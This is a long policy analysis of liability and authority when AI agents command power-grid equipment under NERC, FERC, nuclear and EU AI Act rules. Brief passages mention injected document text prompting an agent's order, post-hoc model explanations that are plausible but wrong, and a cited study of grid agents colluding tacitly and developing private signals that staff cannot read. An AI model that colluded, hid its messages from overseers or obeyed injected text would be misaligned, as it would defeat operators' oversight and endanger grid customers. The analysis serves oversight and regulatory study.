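The transmission operator's first duty is to report the outage. EOP-004, NERC's event reporting standard, covers an uncontrolled loss of at least 200 MW of customer demand for 15 minutes or more. The threshold is 300 MW for companies whose demand peaked at 3,000 MW or more in the previous year. The operator must report within 24 hours of recognising the event, or by the end of the next business day if that is later. It may also have to report to the Department of Energy within hours.

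The company and its regional entity (an enforcement body such as Texas RE) then reconstruct what happened and look for the cause under NERC's event analysis programme, and NERC publishes lessons for the industry. The programme is voluntary and is meant to prevent a repeat, but compliance staff can examine the same outage separately.

The compliance process starts when the company reports its own possible violation or the regional entity opens an investigation. *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization*, in the online federal code (eCFR), requires that FERC be notified of the case promptly, but the case usually stays confidential until it is resolved. Any penalty can take effect on the 31st day after NERC files a notice of it with FERC, and asking FERC to review the penalty does not by itself postpone it.

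Companies usually settle violations. First and Faugust count 1,025 public violations that NERC filed in spreadsheet form from 2011 to 2020, and only 44 had no settlement agreement.

FERC can also investigate and impose penalties itself. It announced a joint inquiry with NERC the day after the 2011 blackout. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014), the team visited sites, interviewed employees and simulated the event. After the inquiry's report came out in May 2012, FERC staff searched the same data for violations and opened confidential investigations of several companies.

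The maximum penalty was still $1,584,648 per violation per day in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. Actual penalties are usually far smaller. FERC notes that, by law, a penalty must bear "a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and take into account efforts to remedy the violation. FERC (2020) gives separate credits for reporting a violation, cooperating, avoiding a trial-type hearing and accepting responsibility.

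The size of the outage counts against the company. Power Magazine reports that Turlock, a California utility, argued that its loss of load caused no actual harm because no customer suffered damage or injury. FERC disagreed and said it would consider how much load a violation had cut off.

### Why the company pays and the vendor does not

The closest precedent for a faulty agent is a database fault at Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which coordinates the grid across parts of 14 states. In January 2016, a program that checked SPP's grid model began switching off alarms for more than 70 high-voltage lines and transformers. Operators could still see the flows on their screens, but the system would not have alerted them to an overload. An SPP engineer found the problem in May 2017, and staff restored the alarms that day. The vendor, GE, supplied a patch in August.

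SPP admitted a violation and agreed to pay $280,000, according to NERC (2022). GE was not a party to the settlement. NERC blamed both the software fault and SPP's weak controls before SPP put the model into service. SPP staff had checked the model, but only before the faulty program ran, so they missed what the program changed. A utility could make the same mistake by checking an agent's proposal and then letting other software alter it before it reaches the equipment.

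The penalty provision in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement of certain provisions* applies to "any person", but a person can violate only a duty that applies to them. Section 215 binds only users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, and a developer that only sells a model is none of these. It is less clear whether a vendor that runs the agent itself is covered, because the federal definition of the bulk-power system includes the control systems needed to operate the network.

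Registered entities can divide duties among themselves. Southern California Edison owned the separation scheme involved in the 2011 blackout and had delegated many of its transmission operator functions to the California grid operator. FERC pursued both companies. A utility cannot transfer regulatory liability to an unregistered vendor by contract, though the contract can require the vendor to reimburse the utility.

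### Breach, care and intent

An outage is not itself a violation, so investigators must find a requirement that the company broke. In the battery example, that may be hard. The rule on the most serious operating limits applies only if the third line had such a limit and exceeded it for longer than the time allowed, and four minutes may be too short. If staff started their Operating Plan as soon as they saw the overload, they met the requirement to do so. The company must also act to maintain reliability, but it could reply that its agent did act, but wrongly. Whether the agent's act counts as the company's own would also matter here.

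In the Southern California Edison case, the separation scheme had worked as designed, but FERC and NERC determined that the company had failed to coordinate it with the turbine controls at the San Onofre nuclear plant and with its neighbour's load shedding. The company neither admitted nor denied a violation. An investigator could similarly ask whether an AI agent's owner had coordinated the agent with other automatic controls, if a standard in force requires that for this type of equipment.

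A company is liable for a clear breach even if nobody intended it. SPP, for example, did not know that its alarms were off. In 2012, a software glitch stopped a monitoring tool at WECC, then the western reliability coordinator, and staff did not use the backup. The next assessment came 58 minutes after the previous one, according to the law firm White & Case, and the regional entity found a violation. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* also describes a utility that lost monitoring and control for 91 minutes after failing to assess a software upgrade.

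Care mainly affects the size of the penalty. SPP received credit for cooperating and admitting the violation, but less than full credit for reporting it, because it had waited months to do so. NERC gave no credit for SPP's compliance programme because its controls had not caught a serious risk sooner. FERC removed a provision from its own guidelines that had automatically withheld this credit whenever senior staff took part in a violation, condoned it or deliberately ignored it.

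### What contracts and tariffs do with the loss

Penalties do not compensate the customers who lost power. Of Southern California Edison's $650,000 penalty, $250,000 went to the US Treasury and NERC, and the company spent the other $400,000 on reliability improvements beyond what the standards required.

Customers who want compensation have to seek it under state law and the utility's tariff, the approved terms of its service. Many tariffs protect the utility from claims over interruptions unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. A factory owner could therefore care more about whether running a poorly tested agent is gross negligence than about whether it violated a NERC standard.

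The utility can try to recover its own losses from the vendor, but software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at an amount based on its fees and exclude indirect losses. If the utility pays $500,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, the vendor would owe the utility at most $500,000, however large the outage. A utility with enough bargaining power could negotiate a higher cap for commands that breach agreed limits.

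Even the penalty can be passed on to others. Under its settlement, SPP could ask FERC for permission to recover the $280,000 through its tariff, and NERC agreed not to send an invoice until that process was over. If FERC approved, the companies that use SPP's services would pay for a mistake they had no part in.

### What evidence survives

TOP-001 accepts operator logs, voice recordings and transcripts, electronic communications, computer logs and control system data as evidence. NERC sets different minimum periods for keeping them:

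| Evidence | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Operator logs and voice recordings, for most requirements | 90 days |
| Other records of the company's actions and Operating Instructions | Current and previous calendar year |
| Proof that assessments took place every 30 minutes | 30 days |
| Proof that the company started its Operating Plan after exceeding a limit | 12 months |
| Records of exceeding the most serious limits for too long | Three calendar years |

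It is unclear which retention period applies to an agent's log. If the log counts as an operator log, the company could delete it after 90 days. If it counts as another kind of electronic record, the company must keep it for one to two years, depending on when in the year the agent acted.

The regional entity can order a company to keep evidence longer, and it should give that order immediately after an outage. Otherwise, the company could lawfully delete the assessment records within a month. SPP could trace its fault back 16 months only because it had kept archives.

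These records might prove that a command went out without explaining why the agent chose it. An investigator would also need:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether an update came before the error, and whether engineers can rerun the same model |
| Inputs, with the time of each measurement | Whether the agent used outdated or false data |
| Standing instructions and typed requests | Whether a person, or text hidden in a document, prompted the order |
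| Every tool call and its result | Which studies the agent ran and what they found |
| Limits and permissions in force | Whether the control system should have blocked the order, and who set the limits |
| Commands received by the equipment | Whether other software changed the order on its way |

TOP-001's lists of evidence are open-ended, so a company may offer these records, but the standard does not specifically require it to create them. Federal rules do require users, owners and operators to provide the information FERC and NERC need. But a vendor that hosts the model may hold the most useful records, and the utility can supply them only if its contract gives it access. The vendor may also have retired the model by the time anyone asks to rerun it.

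### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

A language model can produce an explanation for its order, such as that a line was about to overload. If an investigator asks for one after an outage, the model generates new text from the question and whatever records it receives. The explanation can be plausible but wrong because the model does not retrieve a stored account of the calculation that led to the order.

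Reasoning that the model wrote before sending the order is more useful because it at least shows what the model had written by then. But it may leave out something that influenced the order, and the model might have sent the same order without the reason it gave.

Investigators can test a stated reason by rerunning the agent in a simulator and changing one input at a time. Suppose the agent ordered a battery to charge, and its stated reason was a reading of 103 percent on one line. The investigators run it 50 times with that reading and 50 times with the correct one, 82 percent. If it gives the order 46 times with the bad reading and twice with the correct one, the bad reading was very probably a cause. If it gives the order 46 times with each, the stated reason does not explain the order. The test means little unless the investigators have the exact model version and inputs.

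### Is liability enough?

One argument against new rules for agents is that companies already have good reason to restrain them. A company knows its equipment better than a regulator does, and the threat of a penalty applies to new technology without waiting for a new standard. Companies do take compliance seriously; Southern California Edison had 17 full-time staff working on NERC standards. Companies can also face penalties when their staff ignore automated alarms. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves $1.25M SERC-Entergy Settlement* (2025) describes a $1.25 million penalty after a regional entity alleged that the utility Entergy's staff had ignored high-priority alarms, one of which preceded outages that affected 26 industrial customers.

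The threat is weaker when the penalty comes late. SPP's settlement over the missing alarms came almost five years after its engineer found they were missing. In an older case that more closely resembles the battery outage, a transmission outage in June 2009 cut off 258 MW and about 48,800 customers. NERC (2017) filed the notice of penalty eight years later, enough time for a company to replace its agent several times. The regional entity had set a penalty of $100,000 but reduced it to zero in return for SPP's spending on reliability.

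Penalties may also be small compared with the harm. WECC's $16 million settlement was the last of six over the 2011 blackout (FERC, 2015). The other five ranged from nothing to $12 million and brought the total to $37.9 million, according to *Feds settle on final 2011 southwest blackout penalty* (Energy Policy Update, 2015). First and Faugust put the cost of the 2003 blackout at about $10 billion for 50 million people, or $200 each. At that rate, the 2011 blackout cost the 5 million people it affected $1 billion, and the penalties came to less than 4 percent of that. The comparison is rough because the two outages differed in length, but even if the 2011 blackout cost only a quarter as much, the penalties covered about 15 percent of the loss.

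This gap can make a bad decision profitable. Suppose an agent saves a company $500,000 a year but has a 5 percent chance each year of causing an outage that costs customers $20 million. Customers bear an expected loss of $1 million a year, twice the saving. If the penalty for the outage is $650,000, the company's expected penalty is only $32,500 a year. Repairs, legal costs and damage to its reputation would add to the company's expected loss, but they would have to be large to change the decision.

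Penalties also do not apply to the model developer, which may be best placed to fix the fault. The utility can use its contract to give the developer some incentive to fix it, but a small utility buying a standard product may have little say over the terms.

Liability works better when a specific rule lets regulators penalise a company before anyone loses power. NERC penalised SPP for breaching a standard that required reliability coordinators to have effective alarms, even though SPP found no overload that its operators had missed. An auditor who found an untested agent with no limits on its commands would have no comparable rule to enforce.

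## Commands from parties the standards do not reach

Penalties can deter only companies that the standards cover. Both companies in the battery example were on NERC's register. Many other companies that could run an AI agent are not, and some of them can move more power than a large generating plant.

### How to check whether a company is bound

The company to check is the one that runs the agent, which may be neither its developer nor the owner of the equipment. Four questions usually settle its position:

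1. Is the company on NERC's public register, and for which functions?
2. Does the standard in question apply to any of those functions?
3. If the standard covers only the bulk electric system, is the equipment part of it?
4. If the company is not on the register, do its commands pass through a company that is?

Section 215 covers more parties than the register lists. It applies to every user of the bulk-power system outside Alaska and Hawaii. It excludes local distribution, which FERC identifies by weighing seven factors rather than by a fixed voltage. These include how close the equipment is to retail customers and whether power rarely flows out of the local network. Home batteries and solar panels weaken the case for exclusion on the second factor, because they can push power back towards the high-voltage grid.

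Local distribution is mainly a matter for the states. State utility commissions set many of the terms for connecting customers' equipment, and section 215 leaves states free to protect the reliability of local service as long as they do not contradict a NERC standard. But commissions mostly regulate investor-owned utilities. City-owned and cooperative utilities often answer to their own boards, and a commission's power over a technology company that controls customers' batteries varies from state to state.

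NERC's registration criteria further limit which companies the standards cover. A distribution provider generally has to register if its network connects directly to the bulk electric system and serves a peak demand above 75 MW. NERC can add a smaller company that it finds material to reliability. It can also remove whole categories, as it did in 2015 with companies that only buy and sell power.

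FERC may therefore have authority over a company that is not on the register. A firm that sells the combined output of home batteries in a wholesale market arguably uses the bulk-power system, but all its equipment is on local networks, which Congress left to the states. Whether FERC has authority over such firms makes little practical difference while no standard names them.

### One hundred thousand home batteries

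Suppose a company runs a virtual power plant of 100,000 home batteries, each able to charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts (kW). Its AI agent expects cheap power this evening and tells all of them to start charging at once:

100,000 × 5 kW = 500,000 kW = 500 MW

If the batteries had been discharging at full power, the swing would be 1,000 MW.

The registration threshold of about 20 MW is 4,000 times the size of one of these batteries, and a home battery connects at a few hundred volts, far below the required 60 kilovolts. The batteries' combined capacity does not trigger registration either, because the criteria count small units together only if they feed a common high-voltage connection point.

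For the balancing authority in the earlier examples, 500 MW of unexpected demand would lower frequency by about 0.02 hertz. The limit on its area control error would shrink to about −73 MW, and the error itself would reach −500 MW, nearly seven times the limit. If the imbalance lasted too long, the balancing authority would be in breach of BAL-001, even though another company had caused the imbalance.

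The balancing authority could not order the battery company to stop, either, because TOP-001 does not require the company to obey it. A telephone call from a certified operator would have no more force under the standards than a message from another AI agent. The balancing authority could instruct the distribution provider, but if the provider had no control over the batteries, it might have to disconnect whole neighbourhoods to stop them charging.

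Grid operators are getting better information about such equipment. According to FERC, NERC asked in November 2025 for approval of a glossary definition of "distributed energy resource" and of revised standards on modelling and operating data. Texas RE (2026) reports that FERC approved the revised standards in February 2026. These standards address what grid companies know about small resources but do not govern who may command them.

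### What markets and connection rules require

FERC's Order No. 2222, issued in 2020, requires the regional market operators under its authority to let companies combine small resources and sell their output. An operator may not set the minimum size above 100 kW, so 20 of these batteries would be enough. The company that combines them, called an aggregator, deals with the market for them and has to supply metering data and follow the market's dispatch. The local utility has up to 60 days to check whether the batteries could endanger its network, and market rules must let the utility override a dispatch when safety or reliability requires it.

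None of this involves a review of the software that decides when the batteries charge. The order does not apply to the main Texas market or to regions without an organised market, and some market operators are still putting it into effect. It also does not cover an aggregator that stays out of wholesale markets and only charges its customers' batteries when retail power is cheap.

Market tariffs offer some protection when the aggregator takes part in the market. If the market had accepted an offer to charge at 500 MW, its software would have scheduled other plants to supply the power. The danger is an unscheduled change in power. Tariffs typically charge for the imbalance, but at an illustrative $50 per megawatt-hour, a 500 MW deviation lasting ten minutes would cost the aggregator only about $4,200.

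Equipment on local networks also has to meet technical rules. Most of these come from IEEE 1547, an engineering society's standard that binds equipment owners where a state or utility adopts it. It covers how solar panels, batteries and other small sources behave where they connect to the network. They must stay connected through brief disturbances, help control voltage, respond to changes in frequency and have a port for remote communication.

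IEEE 1547 addresses simultaneous action in one situation, reconnection after an outage. Small units must then either increase their output gradually or wait for a random delay, by default over five minutes. Spread over that time, 500 MW would return at less than 2 MW per second. An aggregator's ordinary command to charge does not trigger this rule.

The standard's frequency response would not help in this case either, because by default it starts only when frequency is 0.036 hertz from normal, and the 500 MW command moves frequency by 0.02 hertz. Electric vehicles that only charge fall outside IEEE 1547 because they never send power to the grid. If 100,000 of them were charging at 7 kW each and an agent stopped them, demand would drop by 700 MW.

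### Bidding software, local networks and manufacturers

The owner of a large battery may leave its daily decisions to a vendor whose software forecasts prices, submits offers to the market and passes the market's targets on to the battery. An offer is not a command, since the market can reject it, but a series of offers can leave the battery empty and unable to follow a later order. If the software sells all the stored energy by five o'clock and the transmission operator orders the battery to discharge at six, the battery's operator may refuse because the battery cannot comply.

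A vendor that runs the plant around the clock may itself have to register as the generator operator, so an investigator should compare the contract with what each company's staff actually do.

Distribution utilities are often on the register, but the standards that apply to them mainly concern protection, load shedding and obeying instructions, and barely cover routine switching on local lines. If a utility's agent moves 60 MW of demand from one substation to another, every switch it operates may be below 100 kilovolts, but the power still leaves the high-voltage network at a different point, which changes the flows there. The transmission operator would see the change only after the switching. State regulators have the clearest authority over such an agent, though they may have no rule about it.

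Manufacturers can have the widest access. A manufacturer that can update 400,000 home inverters of 5 kW each over the internet can affect 2,000 MW, four times the capacity of the battery fleet above. If it never sells power, it has no duties under Order No. 2222. A faulty update could change how every unit responds to voltage, even if each passed its IEEE 1547 tests before sale. At a large registered plant, the CIP standards require the owner to control vendors' remote access. A household has no such duty and probably does not know the access exists.

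| Party | Usually on NERC's register? | Main rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator of home batteries or vehicles | No | Market tariff, if it sells in a wholesale market |
| Vendor of bidding software | No, unless it operates the plant | Contract with the plant's operator |
| Distribution utility | Yes, if large enough | Some NERC standards, and state or local regulation |
| Manufacturer with remote access | No | Contracts and product certification |

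### When many agents follow the same signal

Registering the largest of these companies might not be enough, because agents can together cause trouble that none would cause alone. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) explore this in a power network with four layers: homes, virtual power plants, national grids and the links between countries. They reason through four patterns with AI agents at every layer, though they acknowledge that people run the control centres today.

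Herding starts with a small signal, such as a favourable weather forecast. Several trading agents buy, the price rises, and other agents buy because it is rising. News of the increase then draws in more buyers until the price collapses.

In **tacit collusion**, pricing agents learn that competitors will match a price increase, so prices climb without any agreement between the companies. The risk grows if rival virtual power plants buy their software from the same vendor. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of competing vehicle-charging companies in which AI pricing scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of collusion, a range they interpret as moderate collusion.

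Markets can become chaotic when they combine agents that follow trends, agents that bet against trends, and agents that send misleading signals. Betting against a trend normally steadies prices, but this mix can produce repeated bubbles of unpredictable size.

The last pattern is **private communication**. Agents that learn together can develop signals that people cannot read. One such method that Darius and colleagues cite cut messages between grid agents by 30 to 40 percent while keeping voltage at least as stable. But staff who cannot read the messages would struggle to find the cause of a failure or notice an attacker imitating the messages. Darius and colleagues describe how this could lead to a blackout, which outside intervention such as mandatory security audits might prevent.

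These scenarios are hypothetical, and the first three mainly concern prices. A price spike hurts customers but does not necessarily endanger the grid. Whether a disorderly market would cause a blackout is the least certain part of the analysis.

However, agents that control physical equipment can also herd. If five aggregators each control 100 MW through 20,000 batteries and react to the same price forecast in the same minute, together they move 500 MW. A registration threshold of 200 MW per company would not cover any of them. Each agent might also pass its own tests, which fits the conclusion of Darius and colleagues that safe individual decisions do not guarantee safe collective behaviour.

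### The data centres that switched themselves off

Data centres have already produced this kind of collective response with ordinary automatic controls. In July 2024, repeated faults on a high-voltage line in Virginia made the voltage dip several times. Controls at data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched them from the grid to backup supplies to protect the computers. Some operators had set these controls to switch over after three dips in a minute and to keep the data centre off the grid until staff reconnected it by hand.

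Each setting made sense for the building it protected, but together they left the grid with 1,500 MW of surplus generation. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) attributes the risk from such sites to their size and their sensitivity to changes in voltage and frequency.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when data centres cut their demand by roughly 3,800 MW after a fault on the utility Dominion's Virginia network, according to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026). The grid's protection had cleared the fault as expected. The event was two and a half times the size of the 2024 event, and *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that it was the largest of its kind in PJM's history.

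No mandatory standard applied to the data centres as such on either date. Most of the early dates below come from Lauby (2026), in *NERC Large Load Actions*, and the dates for the federal proceedings come from FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | About 1,500 MW of data centres drop off in Virginia |
| October 2024 | NERC forms a task force on large loads |
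| September 9, 2025 | NERC issues a Level 2 alert with five recommendations |
| October 23, 2025 | The Energy Secretary directs FERC to consider rules for connecting large loads |
| March 18, 2026 | NERC's Standards Committee authorises work on a standard |
| April 1, 2026 | NERC proposes its first registration criteria |
| May 2026 | NERC issues a Level 3 alert on "essential actions" |
| July 16, 2026 | FERC orders NERC to file standards by December 31 |
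| July 22, 2026 | About 3,800 MW drops off in Virginia |
| October 2026 | The standards pass their final ballot |
| November 2026 | NERC submits its proposal to FERC |

The alerts were NERC's fastest tool, but they could reach only companies already on its register. Companies that receive a Level 2 or Level 3 alert must report back to NERC, though an alert is not itself a standard. Responses to the first alert showed that grid companies lacked specific procedures for large loads and that some were waiting for their regional grid operator to act. In the second alert, NERC asked grid companies 29 multiple-choice questions and one open question. It asked them to ensure that data centres did not cut their demand after ordinary faults, although the data centres had no duty to respond.

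In March, NERC planned to file the standards by the end of the year. FERC ordered them in July, which mainly made that voluntary deadline binding. FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". By August, NERC (2026) had concluded that it needed new types of registered entity.

NERC's reliability standards for data centers and crypto loads passed their final ballot on October 15 (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC had aimed for its board to adopt them in December, according to a timetable from ERCOT (2026), but it filed a month earlier. PJM submitted a separate proposal that same month (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

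NERC can therefore extend its rules to companies that were previously only customers. But the filing came 28 months after the first event, and it creates no duties until FERC approves it. NERC spent the first 20 months studying the problem and issuing guidance, and only about eight months on the standards themselves.

### Who the new rules would cover

NERC first proposed to register sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). The version that went to the final ballot covers sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). Under that version, thirty sites of 49 MW each would not have to register, though together they would total 1,470 MW, almost as much as the load that dropped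 off in 2024.

The draft creates two kinds of registered entity, a Computational Load Owner that owns and maintains a site and a Computational Load Operator that runs it. The definition of a site allows several buildings but requires them to be "at a single location" (Mali 2026, *Reliability Compliance Update*). The battery fleet has ten times the capacity of the smallest site that would register, but it is spread over 100,000 locations, so this registration model would not fit it without a different way of counting.

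The definition mentions artificial intelligence only as one of the uses of a site's computers. Coverage depends on how much power the computers draw and at what voltage they connect, not on what they control. A 50 MW site that trains AI models could be covered even if it never sends a command to the grid, while a server that draws 10 kW and directs 500 MW of batteries would not be.

### Electrical behaviour, not decisions

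The August drafts, which Meier summarises, contain three standards:

- **CLO-001** covers connection studies and the data that planners need to model a site.
- **CLO-002** covers operating data, communications and the duty to follow Operating Instructions.
- **CLO-003** covers protection settings and the equipment that records disturbances.

The first batch does not include a requirement to stay connected through a brief voltage dip, the most obvious response to the two Virginia events. In August, a NERC working group was still preparing the formal request to draft one. FERC has given NERC until March 1, 2027 to file a plan for the next phase. Regional rules may arrive sooner. PJM was considering such a requirement in August, and the grid operator MISO has proposed its own rules for loads above 50 MW. MISO would put sites with at least 25 MW of computing equipment in a separate class so that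 it can set requirements specifically for data centres (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*).

None of the three drafts would require testing how an AI system makes decisions. CLO-001 comes closest, because it requires modelling data to describe the computers' expected uses or behaviour and to be updated at least every 13 months. A "qualified change" to a site also requires a new study, and planning coordinators decide what qualifies. A coordinator could include a new program that moves computing work, and therefore demand, between sites. The study would then examine the effect on the grid, but not the quality of the program's decisions. The recorders that CLO-003 requires would capture voltages, currents and breaker operations, but not the basis for those decisions.

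CLO-002 also extends the uncertainty about software commands to a new group of companies. The August draft requires data centres to comply with Operating Instructions and to train staff for spoken, person-to-person ones. If a transmission operator's AI agent, without anyone's approval, signals a data centre to cut 200 MW, the data centre, like the battery's owner, can't be sure the command is an Operating Instruction, because no operating personnel gave it.

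## How nuclear, European, British and US state rules assign control

Other regulators have answered parts of the authority question more directly than NERC. US nuclear rules specify who may operate a reactor's controls, and European law treats some AI used in electricity supply as a regulated product. Britain relies on guidance. Montana has enacted a brief requirement for AI-controlled infrastructure, and California has tried to pass a stricter one.

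### Who may work a reactor's controls

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both US power reactors and the people who operate them. Under 10 CFR 50.54(i), a condition of reactor licences, the plant's owner may not let "anyone who is not a licensed operator or senior operator" manipulate the controls. The NRC defines controls as equipment that, when manipulated, directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down.

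The nuclear rule allows only certain people to perform a particular act, while NERC's certification rule requires a certified person in a position but doesn't specify how much of the work that person must do. A nuclear operator can also lose their own licence, so both the individual and the company are accountable for a wrong command.

The word "anyone" refers to people, which leaves room for automatic equipment. Reactors have always had protection systems that shut the plant down without operator action. The NRC reviews them as part of the plant's design, and the owner may need a licence amendment to change them. An AI agent that raised and lowered a reactor's power would be much harder to reconcile with the rule. The plant's owner would have to show that the agent was approved plant equipment, or that a licensed operator was manipulating the controls through it.

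The older rules restrict even simple automation that responds to the grid. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, concludes that 10 CFR 50.54 does not currently allow load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals about demand.

### What Part 53 changed

On March 25, 2026, the NRC (2026) announced a second set of rules, Part 53, written with new reactor designs in mind. It took effect on April 29 and is optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026), so the older rules still govern plants licensed under them.

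Part 53 classifies plants by how much their safety depends on people. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plant needs human action to limit the harm from some accidents and must have individually licensed operators. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant does not need such action, and its staff work under a general licence that the NRC grants to everyone in a suitable job. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, the holder must be an "individual", and the NRC can suspend the licence of anyone whose conduct endangers safe operation. Software cannot hold either kind of licence. The trainee exemption in eCFR's *General exemptions* does not cover software either, because it applies only to an individual who works the controls in an operator's presence as part of an approved training programme.

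Part 53 therefore keeps the ban on unlicensed people at the controls. The main change for automation is in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, which permits load following if the plant can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. The refusal can come from a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with tighter settings than the ones the plant normally relies on. Any one of these is enough, so the refusal can be fully automatic.

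Suppose a grid operator's AI agent asks a 300 MW reactor to drop to 200 MW in five minutes. That is 20 MW a minute, and the plant's safe limit is 10, so its control system rejects the request. The agent then asks for the same change over ten minutes, and the plant complies. No licensed person has approved either request. The rule applies the same way regardless of who or what sent the signal, because the plant's safety depends on its own check of each request.

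In an emergency, the same section allows the owner to depart from a licence condition if public safety requires it immediately and no adequate action within the licence is apparent. A senior operator or generally licensed operator must approve the departure first. Automation can therefore work within the approved limits, but only a person can authorise exceeding them.

Part 53 also anticipates remote operation and smaller crews, according to *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, PolicyRisk's summary of the final rule. Remote operation moves the operator to another building but does not by itself replace the operator with software.

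The NRC has a separate scale for AI, which it published in its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027:

- **Insight:** a machine assists human decisions that do not affect the plant's safety or control.
- **Collaboration:** a machine makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and a person checks them and carries them out.
- **Operation:** a machine decides and acts under human supervision.
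- **Fully autonomous:** a machine decides and acts without human intervention.

The plan calls these levels "notional". They help the NRC estimate how much review a proposal will need but do not permit or forbid anything. They also classify systems by whether a person is watching, regardless of any limits engineers have set in advance. With the same software and access to equipment, the battery agent would be at the Operation level if an operator watched it and fully autonomous if nobody did.

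### When European law treats grid AI as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that performs some other function in a control room, so most cases depend on what "safety component" means.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. It excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

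The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, determines its intended purpose. A vendor that sold the battery agent as overload protection would have trouble denying a safety purpose, since an overloaded line can sag into trees or suffer damage. But it could instead sell the software as a tool for cheaper dispatch and point out that relays protect the line separately. The regulator would then have to rely on the consequences of failure. One wrong order for 150 MW might endanger nobody if other generators absorb it, but a fault that builds up to 600 MW, as in the earlier example, would give the regulator a much stronger case.

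The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are narrower. A system qualifies only if it itself directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which rules out tools that only inform, support or optimise. The Commission published the draft in May, before the amendment became law, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The guidelines will not be binding, but national authorities will probably start from them.

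The European Commission's draft electricity examples, on its web page *Critical Infrastructure*, are hard to reconcile. The Commission classes a system that detects anomalies as high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check. A system that forecasts grid imbalances is also not high-risk, although the Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability.

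None of the electricity examples sends commands. The nearest comparison is road traffic software, which is high-risk if it adjusts traffic lights but not if it analyses traffic without triggering changes. The Commission also excludes a tool that warns a control room of a coming outage, partly because it does not act by itself. An agent that orders a battery to charge acts by itself, so these comparisons favour treating it as high-risk.

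*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists six safety functions, one of which is controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. An agent that arms a Remedial Action Scheme or changes load-shedding relay settings would fall under this function even if it never sent an order to a power plant.

Another condition in the draft, according to McCann FitzGerald, is that the company using the system must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. A national transmission operator is an obvious candidate for designation, but a company that controls 100,000 home batteries may not be, so these duties might not apply to its agent.

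### What the high-risk duties require, and when

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document its design, build in automatic logging, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cyber security. For electricity supply, the provider assesses its own compliance and needs no outside certificate. The company that uses the system must assign people with the training and authority to oversee it, and must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

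Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

Article 14 allows a high-risk agent to act without a person approving each command. The provider must still show that oversight would be effective, which is hard for an agent that sends 2,400 commands an hour. A stop button may satisfy the wording, but a large error could still occur before anyone presses it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A company with a turnover of €5 billion could therefore be fined up to €150 million.

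These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems. An agent that enters service before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities, which have until August 2, 2030 to comply. Identical agents could therefore fall under different rules if one entered service a week earlier. The amendment does not specify whether installing a new AI model counts as a significant change. If a new model does not count, an agent could stay exempt for years even if the model that chooses its commands is replaced several times.

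Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management for AI providers. The others were still in development.

Some grid companies are preparing for broader duties than the Commission's draft guidelines suggest. Picault and Goubet treat human oversight as a requirement of the Act even for RTE's agents that only run simulations. Under the draft, those agents would probably not be safety components.

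### How the AI Act fits Europe's grid codes

The EU's system operation guideline (Regulation 2017/1485), not the AI Act, determines who must obey an order. It makes each transmission system operator responsible for remedial actions on its network. When an operator takes such an action, the affected power plants and distribution companies connected to the transmission network must follow its instructions.

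The duty refers to instructions given by the transmission system operator, which is a company. It has no equivalent of NERC's phrase "by operating personnel", so a European battery owner would find it harder to argue that an agent's order was not an instruction. The guideline also requires operators to train and certify the employees who run the system in real time, and it bars uncertified employees from working unsupervised in the control room. As with PER-003, it is uncertain how a rule about employees applies to software.

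The guideline already allows machines to act alone. It requires automatic frequency restoration, Europe's counterpart of automatic generation control, to work in a closed loop, but it specifies that function in detail, including the input and the output. It does not similarly permit an agent to look for any kind of problem and act on it alone.

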